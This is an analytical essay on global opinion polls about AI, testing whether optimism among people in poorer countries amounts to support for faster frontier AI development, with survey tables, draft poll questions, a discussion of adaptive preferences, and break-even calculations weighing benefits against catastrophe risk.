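The most relevant recent poll on loss of control is a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. Eight of the countries were advanced economies: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore and the United States. The other seven were Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. The firm has no connection with Public First Action, an American political group that Anthropic funds.

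In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson report that just over a third of respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. Respondents' most common fears about AI included losing jobs, losing human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

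This shows that non-specialists also fear losing control of AI. But the figures combine all 15 countries, which could hide a large difference between rich and poor ones in either direction. For example, if 34% of the whole sample ranked AI as a top concern and every country counted equally, an average of 45% in the eight advanced economies would mean about 21% in the other seven, while an average of 25% would mean about 44%.

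*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job losses were the top fears in the United States. The ranking is less clear for poorer countries, and the order may differ in Nigeria or Vietnam.

Public First has also asked each year since 2024 whether AI will make things better or worse for respondents themselves, for society and for the next generation. The share of Americans who expected AI to make society better fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2026, while the share who expected it to make society worse rose from 34% to 40%. Dahlkamp reports that the belief that AI will be good for society has remained widespread in India. However, this question is about AI's likely overall effect, and someone who thinks AI will probably help society may still see a small chance of disaster.

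In the poorest countries, the 2021 World Risk Poll comes closest to asking about autonomous machines, because its wording mentions robots. Many people in Eastern Africa expected harm. Some may have imagined robots out of control and others robots taking their jobs, but their one-word answers don't distinguish between these fears.

In its telephone survey, the UNDP asked people how much control they felt they had over their lives now, and how much they expected to have in five years as AI became part of everyday life. Younger people expected to lose less control than older people did. The answers do not measure belief in an AI takeover, because someone might expect to lose control for a reason such as a bank's software refusing them a loan.

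Some people seem willing to give AI a good deal of control. In the Global Dialogues, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives could. Only about 34% trusted the companies that make AI. Someone who gives all three answers may mainly be expressing a low opinion of politicians, but the combination shows that people can distrust AI companies and still place considerable trust in their products.

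These surveys give little idea of how many people in low-income countries fear a catastrophe from AI. This isn't evidence that they are unconcerned, because people can't report this fear if they aren't asked about it, and those who have never heard of AI can't have considered its dangers.

Rankings of concerns can also make poor people look less worried about AI than they are. Two people might be equally afraid of losing human control over AI. One has a secure income and few other troubles, and ranks that fear third. The other worries more about food, rent, a sick child, violence and the next harvest, and ranks it sixth. A pollster who asks for the top three concerns will record only the first person's fear.

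## Whether optimism about AI is support for faster development

Premise 3 of the argument from optimism says that people who are hopeful about AI want it developed faster. But someone who is "in favour of AI" may favour any of five things:

1. using AI tools
2. wider access to existing tools, for example through cheaper mobile data
3. national investment in AI, such as public money for a data centre
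4. light regulation, so that companies can build and sell AI with few legal limits
5. faster frontier development

A hypothetical teacher in Kisumu, in western Kenya, plans her lessons with a free chatbot. She wants cheaper data so that her pupils can use it too, and she thinks the government should pay for a better Swahili version. But she also wants strict rules for AI companies, because a fraudster cloned her brother's voice last year. She sees no hurry about the next model, because the current one explains fractions well. She would sincerely tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, yet she would oppose light regulation and faster frontier development.

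### Advancing AI or protecting industries

In its 2025 survey for Google, Ipsos asked people in 21 countries which was "more important, even if neither is exactly right": "Fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation" or "Protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation". This may be the closest any large survey in middle-income countries has come to asking about the pace of AI development.

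The table gives the results for eleven of the countries, along with the answers to two related questions. One asked whether people supported government investment in high-speed internet and electricity generation for AI. The other asked them to say either that their country's economy can benefit from AI or that the country's limits on AI will prevent this.

| Country | Innovation more important | Protecting industries more important | Support government investment | Country's limits will prevent benefits |
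|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 71% | 29% | 84% | 35% |
| Argentina | 68% | 32% | 65% | 43% |
| Mexico | 66% | 34% | 74% | 39% |
| Brazil | 62% | 38% | 64% | 38% |
| South Africa | 47% | 53% | 75% | 49% |
| India | 46% | 54% | 74% | 33% |
| South Korea | 70% | 30% | 82% | 21% |
| Japan | 67% | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| Germany | 63% | 37% | 59% | 41% |
| Britain | 54% | 46% | 60% | 35% |
| United States | 53% | 44% | 53% | 30% |

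Richer and poorer countries barely differ on the choice between innovation and protection. On average, 58% of respondents chose innovation across the 15 high-income countries and 60% across the six middle-income ones. In the same survey, the two groups differed by about 18 points on excitement.

Excitement about AI is also a poor predictor of which aim people in a country prefer. Indians were much more excited than the Japanese, but they were the least likely of any nationality surveyed to choose innovation. Across the 21 countries, the correlation between the share who were more excited and the share who chose innovation is about 0.25, which could easily be due to chance with so few countries.

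In both India and South Africa, at least 28% of respondents supported government investment and also put protecting industries first. The Indian figure is the smallest possible overlap between the 74% who supported investment and the 54% who put protecting industries first.

In its release on the survey, Ipsos describes the overall result, 58% for innovation and 41% for protection, as a lean towards innovation. The wording probably favoured innovation, because it set medicine, which almost everyone values, against "industries", which few people feel attached to. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a 2026 poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten called it highly important for the government to protect the country's workforce, while about half said so about promoting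 technological innovation. That poll had people rate each aim separately rather than choose between two, but protection would probably have drawn more support in Nigeria as well if the question had said "workers" instead of "industries".

A bigger problem for premise 3 is that neither option mentions speed. Hospitals could use existing models to find new treatments while AI laboratories slowed down, and a government could protect its taxi drivers without affecting OpenAI's plans.

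Some of the same respondents also had a strong reason for caution, because they thought AI was likely to destroy humanity by 2050. When Ipsos asked how likely this was, 46% of respondents in India said extremely or very likely, the highest share in the survey, followed by 38% in South Africa. The share was 23% in Nigeria and 18% in the United States. Since 69% of Indian respondents were more excited than concerned about AI, at least 15% must have held both views.

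That combination is hard to take entirely at face value, because some respondents may rate most outcomes as likely. Indians also gave high ratings to good outcomes, with 52% calling it extremely or very likely that AI would create enough abundance for people to live on. Still, if even half of the 46% meant their answer, a great many people in India might welcome a slowdown, despite the country's enthusiasm in polls.

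### Whether AI needs regulation

The strongest polling evidence for premise 3 concerns regulation. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 70% of people across 47 countries agreed that regulation of AI "is needed", 17% disagreed and 13% were unsure. India was the only country where fewer than half agreed (48%). The next lowest was the United Arab Emirates (57%), and the highest was Finland (86%).

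People in emerging economies were also more likely to think that current laws and safeguards were sufficient (55%, compared with 37% in advanced economies) and that there was already too much regulation of AI (38%, compared with 20%). Majorities in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said there was too much. Light regulation therefore seems to have support among online respondents in some poorer countries, although opinion across emerging economies was split, and 32% disagreed that there was too much.

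Few of these people could have been judging actual laws. Across the 47 countries, 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Even in China, where awareness was highest, 51% did not know of any. In India, 73% thought the safeguards were sufficient. Since awareness there was no higher than in China, at least about a quarter of Indian respondents must have thought so without knowing of any AI law, regulation or policy in their country.

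The questions were also about particular applications of AI, so they are a better measure of how people want companies to use the technology than of how fast they want new models developed. In all 47 countries, at least 60% of respondents thought that international law should regulate AI. Someone in India might reasonably find Indian rules on AI products too strict and still want a treaty that covers laboratories in California and Beijing.

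*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also measures support for regulation, in countries including Brazil, China, India, South Africa, Germany and the United States. Regulation can slow AI down, but it can also speed up adoption by making people trust the products, so a person's view on regulation is weak evidence of their view on how fast AI should develop.

### How Americans answer when pollsters ask about speed

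Pollsters in the United States have asked directly about the pace of AI. They include Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026), which polls for *The Economist*. YouGov ran a second poll (2026) three weeks after its first. The last row of the table shows the Associated Press and NORC poll.

| When | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
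|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

The drop from 71% to 65% between the two YouGov polls is probably due to the answer options. The first poll's answers add up to 100%, which suggests that people could not say they were unsure. Excluding unsure respondents, 74% in the second poll said AI was moving too fast, so opinion had hardly changed.

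YouGov's May poll can also be used to test premise 3. In that poll, 25% of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, but only 2% thought AI was moving too slowly. Even if everyone in that 2% were an optimist, they would make up only about one in twelve optimists. So at least in the United States, the great majority of optimists do not want AI to go faster.

Optimists may not want AI development to go slower, either. "Acceleration" includes declining to slow AI down, and the 27% who thought the pace was about right could in principle include nearly all of the optimists. The American figures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that optimists want faster development, but they don't show whether optimists would oppose a slowdown.

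Other polls include the possible drawbacks of a slower or faster pace in the question. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if this led to mistakes. Giving each option a drawback is good, but the wording also assumes that the slow option will "get it right", which nobody can guarantee.

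The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants much stricter limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 Americans in autumn 2025. It reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Only 5% wanted companies to develop expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

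The phrase "until it is proven safe" encourages people to support a pause, and a sponsor with the opposite aim might have asked about a pause that delays cures for cancer. But the results are close to those of the more neutral polls, so the sponsor may have had little influence on them.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives the polling firm Bryson Gillette's full results, shows that many respondents were both hopeful and cautious about AI. They read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Afterward, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, but 57% said that companies should never develop it, or should do so only once it is proven safe and controllable. At least 40% must therefore have given both answers.

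Bryson Gillette also found some support for premise 3, since 39% of people who used AI every day and 52% of people who worked in AI favored unrestricted development. Online respondents in Nigeria and India are mostly AI users, so they might be more open to fast development than Americans in general. However, even daily users were more likely to favor regulating AI the way governments regulate software or medicines than to favor unrestricted development.

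### Missing questions in poorer countries

There seems to be no published survey on whether people in low-income countries think AI is developing too fast. National polls in India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia also seem to lack comparable questions.

Large international surveys cover related topics but do not show whether people want faster AI development. In the Public First survey that Zhang and Johnson describe, for example, a person who ranked AI development among their top concerns probably leans towards caution, but may only want better rules. The Global Dialogues results on jobs, children and trust in companies do not measure views on pace either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes the project's data as open to anyone, so many researchers could benefit from a question on pace in a future round.

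General attitudes toward AI can't show whether people want it developed faster. In September 2026, two surveys of 37 countries came out within a week of each other. Gallup's found that optimism outweighed concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew's found that more people expected AI to cause job loss than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Someone could cite the first to support faster development and the second to support delay, but neither finding is about speed.

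The American results do not necessarily apply to Kenya. Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, so Kenyans may well be less keen on a slowdown. But some people who work on AI in Africa question the pace. At an AI summit in India, Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, told the development news site Devex, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down." This is one expert's view, and it shows only that not everyone who wants AI to serve poorer countries is enthusiastic about speed.

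### Trust in regulators

In its 2025 survey, Pew asked how much people trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the share of people who had some or a lot of trust in each.

| Country | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
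| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

Trust in one's country to regulate AI could affect views on pace in two ways. It might make people comfortable with fast development, because they expect their government to deal with any problems. Or their optimism might depend on the government keeping control, in which case they would turn against AI if it started to develop faster than regulators could handle. Under either explanation, excited people would be more trusting, so the link that Poushter and colleagues found between excitement and trust in 19 countries doesn't show which explanation is right. In Indonesia, for example, 81% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate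 it, compared with 69% of those who were mainly concerned.

The 19 countries do not include India, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, where Pew found no statistically significant difference. That may be because few people there were mainly excited, which makes a difference harder to detect. In India, almost everyone expressed trust, so any difference would also have been small.

Survey results from India give some support to the idea that trust makes people relaxed about AI. Indians were the most trusting respondents in Pew's survey and the least likely in the Melbourne survey to say that AI needs regulation. But in Ipsos's survey they were also the most likely to say that protecting industries through regulation matters more than innovation, which fits better with the idea that their optimism depends on AI being controlled.

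In the United States, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% on the Democratic side. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said AI was moving too fast. Republicans were thus more trusting and slightly less likely to say AI was moving too fast, but most still said so. The effect of trust looks small, though the polls were a year apart and partisans differ in many other ways.

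The Melbourne survey provides the most direct evidence for the view that optimism is conditional. It asked whether people would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as accuracy checks, human oversight and laws on responsible use. On average across the assurances, 83% said yes, including 89% in Nigeria. However, it is easy to agree that safeguards would increase trust, and people who agree would not necessarily lose their current optimism without them.

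Trust in one's own government does not easily explain optimism about AI in Nigeria. Nigerians give some of the most optimistic answers in online polls, but fewer than half trust their country to regulate AI. In Ipsos's survey, 73% of Nigerian respondents had a lot of confidence or total confidence in technology companies to oversee AI in the public interest, compared with 37% for their government.

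Some answers about trust probably have little to do with AI. Only 46% of Indians told Pew that they had heard at least a little about AI, so at least 43% trusted India to regulate a technology they did not report having heard of. They were presumably expressing confidence in their government. Pew also found that people's trust in the United States, China and the European Union on AI closely follows their general opinion of them.

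A pollster could test whether optimism about AI depends on control by telling a random half of respondents that their government will supervise new AI systems and the other half that companies will decide alone. If it does, far fewer people in the second group should welcome the systems.

Both readings, though, have similar implications for the argument about acceleration. A person who trusts a government to regulate AI is leaving the judgement about pace partly to that government. Most frontier laboratories are in the United States and China, and 79% of Nigerians trust each of those countries to regulate AI. The US government could cite that trust just as fairly for a decision to slow frontier development as for a decision not to.

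### Why an optimist might want speed

The best argument for treating optimism about AI as support for faster development is that people who expect AI to improve their lives have a reason to want it sooner, since each year of delay is a year without those improvements. A mother who expects AI to bring reliable malaria diagnosis to her village has a stronger reason than most, because her child may need it before it arrives. On this view, pollsters do not need to ask separately whether people want faster development.

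Optimism does provide such a reason, but the reason has limits even for someone who cares only about their own life. Suppose a person has *T* years left. Each year is worth *w* to them without advanced AI and *w + g* with it. A one-year delay costs them *g*. A catastrophe that kills them costs about *T × (w + g)*. If the risks are small, the delay is worth it when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than:

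g / (T × (w + g))

Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and advanced AI would make each of those years 50% better. A year's delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The threshold rises to 1.25 points if AI would make each year twice as good, and to 2.25 points if it would make each year ten times as good, but it can't exceed 2.5 points however large the gains. Greater optimism does make speed more attractive, but even an extreme optimist should want a year's delay if they think it would cut the risk by 3 points, because a catastrophe would also destroy the gains.

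The threshold is higher for people with fewer years left, and could approach 10 points for someone with ten years left. It is also higher for people whose lives are hard now, because *w* is smaller for them. This somewhat supports the idea that the worst-off have more reason to hurry. But the sum includes only the person's own life, and the mother in the example would probably count her child's 60 or 70 years as well.

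The calculation also assumes that a year's delay at the frontier postpones all of the gains by a year. A village whose clinic still lacks electricity and a trained nurse could lose almost nothing from the delay. People may also care about the order of events. A call-centre worker in Manila could expect AI to improve healthcare and still want a few years to retrain before AI takes over their job.

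Optimism about AI is only weak evidence that a person would prefer faster development, unless one also knows what they think about the risks and which gains they think depend on new models.

### Two questions that would measure views on pace

Interviewers asking about the pace of AI development should first find out whether people have heard of AI and describe it with local examples, as Gallup does in its 2026 World Poll. But they should ask everyone about pace, and report the answers of people who had not heard of AI separately.

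The question should also offer a choice of answers, to limit people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. Researchers who prefer agree/disagree statements can include opposite versions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how far they agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with a version that began "I oppose".

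The first draft question asks only about frontier development, in everyday words:

> Some companies are working on new AI systems that could do much more than today's. Should they develop these new systems faster than they do now, at about the same speed, or more slowly? Or are you not sure?

The second gives a cost on each side and separates new systems from access to existing ones:

> Suppose companies took several more years to develop much more powerful AI. People could keep using today's AI tools. Some people say the delay would be good, because there would be more time to prevent harm. Others say it would be bad, because new benefits would come later. Do you think the delay would be mostly good, mostly bad, or make little difference, or are you not sure?

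Interviewers should reverse the order of "faster" and "more slowly", and of the two arguments, for a random half of respondents. They should also test the translations on a few dozen people in each country, because "more powerful" could suggest electricity or political power.

The same people should also answer the AI Monitor's question on benefits and drawbacks. Analysts could then count how many optimists in Nigeria or Malawi want faster frontier development, how many would mind a delay, and how many have no view. These counts would replace the guesswork behind premise 3.

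## Whether what people say they want shows what would serve the worst-off

Premise 4 of the argument from optimism treats a poll both as evidence of what would probably benefit people and as a statement of what they want, which counts even if they are mistaken.

What people say they want from AI can be used as evidence of what would benefit them or as a statement of their will. The first use fails if they have misjudged what AI will do for them, and the second fails if the decision isn't theirs alone to make.

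Polls usually ask people for a judgement about AI, such as whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The answers are better evidence of what people believe about AI than of what they want.

### What people can know about AI's benefits

People generally know their own needs. A woman who walks four hours to a clinic with a feverish child knows better than an economist what a diagnosis by phone would be worth to her. If a pollster asked which of her problems she most wanted solved, her answer would be very good evidence of what would serve her.

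But whether AI serves her also depends on how the technology develops and who receives it, and few people anywhere know that, even at the leading laboratories. Asking more people helps only a little. Averaging 20,000 guesses cancels random errors, but not an error that most people share from hearing the same news and advertisements.

One set of expectations can be compared with later estimates of AI use. In the UNDP's telephone survey, around the start of 2025, an average of 66% of people in five countries with low or medium human development expected to use AI within a year. A little over a year later, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 17.6% of people aged 15 to 64 were using generative AI in India, 11.4% in Pakistan, 10.1% in Nigeria and 7.8% in Bangladesh. The fifth country, Comoros, is not in Microsoft's table.

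The two measures differ because the UNDP asked about AI in general. Someone whose clinic uses AI to read X-rays might count that as using it, but Microsoft would not. Still, unless Microsoft has missed most users, access grew far more slowly than people in these countries expected.

### Hope and access

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of rich industrial countries and a Global South of mostly poorer ones. The table shows the share of working-age people in each who use generative AI. The late 2025 figures also appear in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the April to June 2026 figures come from a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9.

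| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | South's rate as a share of the North's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 57% |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 57% |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 56% |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 56% |

Use has grown at nearly the same rate in both groups, by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period, so the gap between them is widening in percentage points but has hardly changed in proportion.

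People's hopes for AI can be higher or lower than their access to it would suggest. In Ipsos's online survey for Google, 80% of Nigerian respondents were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 34% of Canadians. Yet Microsoft estimates that 37.3% of working-age Canadians use generative AI, nearly four times the Nigerian share.

In the eight countries where about half of the world's extremely poor people live, Microsoft's estimates of AI use in early 2026 range from 7.6% in Ethiopia, Sudan and Tanzania to 17.6% in India. These estimates are rough. Microsoft adjusts its own usage data for internet access, population and the devices people use. It probably estimated some countries by region, because twelve West African countries, including Nigeria, have identical figures in every period, as do eight countries in and around East Africa. The estimates are also national averages, so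 the rate among the extremely poor is presumably lower.

Microsoft attributes the gap in AI use to a lack of reliable electricity, internet connections and digital skills. About 66% of people in the Global South have internet access, compared with 90% in the North. If the South had the North's level of access and the same share of its internet users used AI as now, its rate of AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling than those online.

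In October 2026 the World Bank wrote that technology itself was no longer the biggest bottleneck, and that about 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa were still offline.

Faster frontier development can widen access by making AI work in more languages. On a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in early 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026, and Microsoft names this improvement in the models as one reason, along with government policy and a craze for AI-made cartoon images. If models improved as much in Yoruba or Swahili, some poor people would gain from faster frontier development.

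But South Korea is a rich country where nearly everyone was already online, so language was one of the few barriers left. Microsoft estimates that use of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, and attributes this to the chatbot being free and to promotion with partners such as the telecoms company Huawei.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is more hopeful. It says that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That is fast, but roughly three-quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so their share of the traffic was smaller than their share of the population. The traffic figure also doesn't show how much people in low-income countries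 use ChatGPT.

People can benefit from AI without using a chatbot. According to the same report, many of the gains so far come from algorithms that make predictions, such as weather forecasts for farmers, and simple tools can reach people by text message or voice call on a basic phone. A farmer in Bihar who plants at the right time because of an AI forecast has benefited, but Microsoft wouldn't count her as a user, so its figures probably understate how many poor people AI already helps. But this kind of help depends mainly on someone adapting and delivering existing tools.

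### Preferences shaped by hardship

Long hardship can affect what people say even about their own needs. An adaptive preference is one shaped by a person's restricted options, so it may understate what would be good for them.

In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes two versions of the idea of adaptive preferences. One is the social theorist Jon Elster's 1983 account of "sour grapes", in which a fox that can't reach some grapes tells itself that they are sour and stops wanting them. According to Elster, this happens unconsciously, because it is painful to keep wanting what one can't have.

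The economist Amartya Sen wrote that a hungry, sick and homeless person may still report being happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". He concluded that happiness and satisfied desires are poor measures of how well someone's life is going.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argued that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy, including some of women's preferences about their own lives. To avoid forcing anything on people, she wants governments to secure capabilities, meaning real opportunities, and let people decide whether to use them. This approach suits the diffusion of AI, since a government can give a village an internet connection and a health tool in its own language, and villagers who dislike the tool can ignore it. It is a poor fit for frontier development, because nobody can opt out of living in a world with much more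 powerful AI.

Elster and Sen raise problems for different uses of a poll. Breakey points out in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that Elster objected to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous. If Elster is right, they carry less weight as an expression of people's will. Sen argues that people can be content in terrible conditions, which makes their contentment weaker evidence that something benefits them.

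It isn't clear how common adaptation is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But she also cites David Clark's review of the evidence in development studies, which found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

If sour grapes affect attitudes to AI, people who can't get it should be inclined to say it isn't worth having. The World Risk Poll of 2021 fits this, since 28% of people without internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 44% of people with access. People without access may also have heard less about AI, or judged correctly that it would do little for them. But if sour grapes explain part of the difference, polls of poor people understate what AI could do for them, which would strengthen the case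 for acceleration.

Hardship can also make people easier to please. Someone who has never seen a doctor may be delighted with a medical chatbot that a Londoner would call unsafe. We can infer from their enthusiasm that the chatbot is better than no care, which is useful to know, but we learn very little about how good it is. So we can't tell from the theory of adaptive preferences alone in which direction to correct a poll. The direction depends on who answered and what they were comparing AI with.

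### The danger of overruling the poor

The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse because it lets wealthy outsiders dismiss answers they dislike without learning anything about the people who gave them. A critic of AI could attribute every hopeful answer from Lagos to desperation, and an enthusiast could attribute every fearful answer from rural Tanzania to low aspirations.

The philosopher Serene Khader has tried to keep the idea while guarding against this. In her account, an adaptive preference is one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person might well change under better ones. She doesn't think that people with such preferences are irrational or lack autonomy. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes three mistakes that outsiders tend to make:

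- They treat a choice between bad options as if it showed what the person would choose from good ones.
- They overlook trade-offs. Khader's example is a woman who risks exposure to HIV rather than anger her husband, because she could lose her income and physical safety.
- They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

Enthusiasts for AI, like its critics, often misread the choices people make when their options are bad. If a mother consults a chatbot because the nearest nurse is 40 kilometres away, her choice shows only that she prefers the chatbot to nothing. She might still prefer to see a nurse, and she might rather have a bus to the clinic than a better chatbot.

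Khader proposes that outsiders discuss with people what a good life would require and what stands in the way, instead of correcting their answers from a distance. The reviewer is sympathetic but asks why a sensible choice under bad conditions should be called an adaptive preference. This objection seems right for most of the AI cases. If a villager reasonably accepts unreliable medical advice because there is no clinic, the problem is the lack of a clinic, and her preference needs no correction.

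*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises the related worry that theories that count only desires meeting some stricter standard may encourage governments to override what people want. A survey researcher who corrects for adaptation faces the same temptation, because there is no agreed limit on how much correction is reasonable.

A policy can go against poor people's wishes without being paternalistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a policy is paternalistic when the person it affects would prefer not to be treated that way and its only justification is that it makes that person better off. If the US government slowed frontier AI development to protect everyone, including Americans, and most Nigerians objected, the policy might be unfair to Nigerians, but it would not be paternalistic towards them.

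Both slowing AI down and speeding it up for the sake of the poor could be called paternalistic. It would be paternalistic to ban medical chatbots in Nigeria for the sake of patients who want to use them, or to speed up AI purely for the good of Tanzanians who don't want it. In 2021, 62% of people in Tanzania expected AI to mostly do harm.

### Risk-taking by people who face an early death

People who favour accelerating AI have a good reply to the worry about risk. Someone likely to die young of a treatable disease may reasonably accept a danger that a healthy person in Geneva would refuse. Doctors let some dying patients try experimental drugs for much the same reason, and few people think those patients are confused about their interests.

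Suppose a woman will die in 3 years without treatment but would live for 40 with it. Faster frontier development adds *q* to her chance of getting treatment in time, and adds *p* to the chance of a catastrophe that soon kills everyone. Without the speed-up she can expect 3 more years. With it she can expect (1 − *p*) × (3 + 37*q*). If she cares only about the length of her own life, the speed-up is worth it when:

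p < 1 − 3 / (3 + 37q)

The last column of the table shows what happens if she also has two children, who would each live another 60 years without a catastrophe and whose prospects would otherwise stay the same.

| Added chance of treatment in time (*q*) | Highest added risk worth taking, for her own life | Highest added risk worth taking, counting her children |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 2.9% |
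| 1% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.03% |

The reply is therefore correct about her own life. Even if faster AI raised her chance of getting treatment by only one percentage point, she could rationally accept an 11% risk of catastrophe in exchange.

But it depends heavily on *q*, which may be tiny for a treatable disease. The drugs already exist, but she lacks a stocked clinic or the money to reach one. Faster work at an AI laboratory in San Francisco may hardly change that, while supplying drugs to her district could save her without adding to the risk of catastrophe. The case for speed is stronger when nobody knows how to treat the disease, because more capable AI might find a cure, though the cure would still have to reach her within three years.

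The comparison with experimental drugs is also limited because those drugs mainly endanger the patients who take them. A doctor would not give a dying patient a drug with a 3% chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, however much the patient wanted it. The children's column shows how much the risk to others matters, and the two children are only some of the people who would share it.

### A break-even example

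A similar sum works for the worst-off as a group. Suppose that advanced AI would bring them 1 unit of benefit a year, and that acceleration makes it arrive 5 years sooner. They gain 5 units. Suppose also that the speed-up adds to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost them 50 units. Acceleration pays for them if:

added chance × 50 < 5

The added chance must therefore be below 10%.

If only a fifth of the benefit reaches the worst-off, because most lack the electricity, connection or nurse needed to use it, they gain 1 unit instead of 5. They would still lose 50 in a catastrophe, since it would kill people whether or not they have a phone. The added chance of catastrophe must then be below 2% for them to gain on balance.

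The table repeats the sum for smaller and larger losses.

| Share of the benefit that reaches the worst-off | Loss of 20 units | Loss of 50 units | Loss of 500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| Half | 12.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| A fifth | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

Someone who thinks a five-year speed-up would add 3 percentage points to the risk of a 50-unit loss should support the speed-up if at least half its benefit would reach the worst-off, and oppose it if only a fifth would. Two people could agree completely about the dangers of AI and still disagree about acceleration because one expects it to bring electricity to clinics in Mozambique sooner.

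Polls don't measure how much faster development adds to the risk, or the share of the benefit. Ipsos asked people how likely AI was to destroy humanity by 2050, but that question covers the total risk, and the calculation depends on how much of it comes from speed. One person might put the total risk at 30% and think a five-year delay would barely change it, while another might put it at 3% and attribute nearly all of it to haste.

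Microsoft's figures don't show the share either. AI use in the Global South is 56% of the rate in the North, but the worst-off are not typical residents of the South, and an hour with a chatbot may help a rural teacher much more than a banker.

Polls could help estimate the size of the benefit. Pollsters could ask people in Malawi how much time and money they lose because they have no doctor, and what they would give up for a reliable diagnosis by phone. Economists would still have to estimate how many people would get such a service and when, and AI researchers would have to estimate how much a faster pace would add to the danger.

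### What prioritarian weights change

The calculation so far includes only the worst-off. A government would also have to consider everyone else, and prioritarians would give the worst-off extra weight. Whether this favours a faster pace of AI depends on how the benefits and losses are divided.

Suppose acceleration brings a total of 5 units of benefit, and a catastrophe would cause 50 units of harm, 25 to the worst-off and 25 to everyone else. The table shows the highest added chance of catastrophe at which acceleration is still worthwhile, first with equal weights and then with triple weight for the worst-off.

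| Benefit to the worst-off | Benefit to everyone else | Equal weights | Triple weight for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | 13% |

In the top row, for example, the weighted benefit is 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, and the weighted loss is 3 × 25 + 25 = 100. Giving the worst-off triple weight weakens the case for speed if most of the benefit goes to people who are well off, and strengthens it if most of the benefit goes to the worst-off. The weight makes no difference when the benefit is divided in the same way as the loss.

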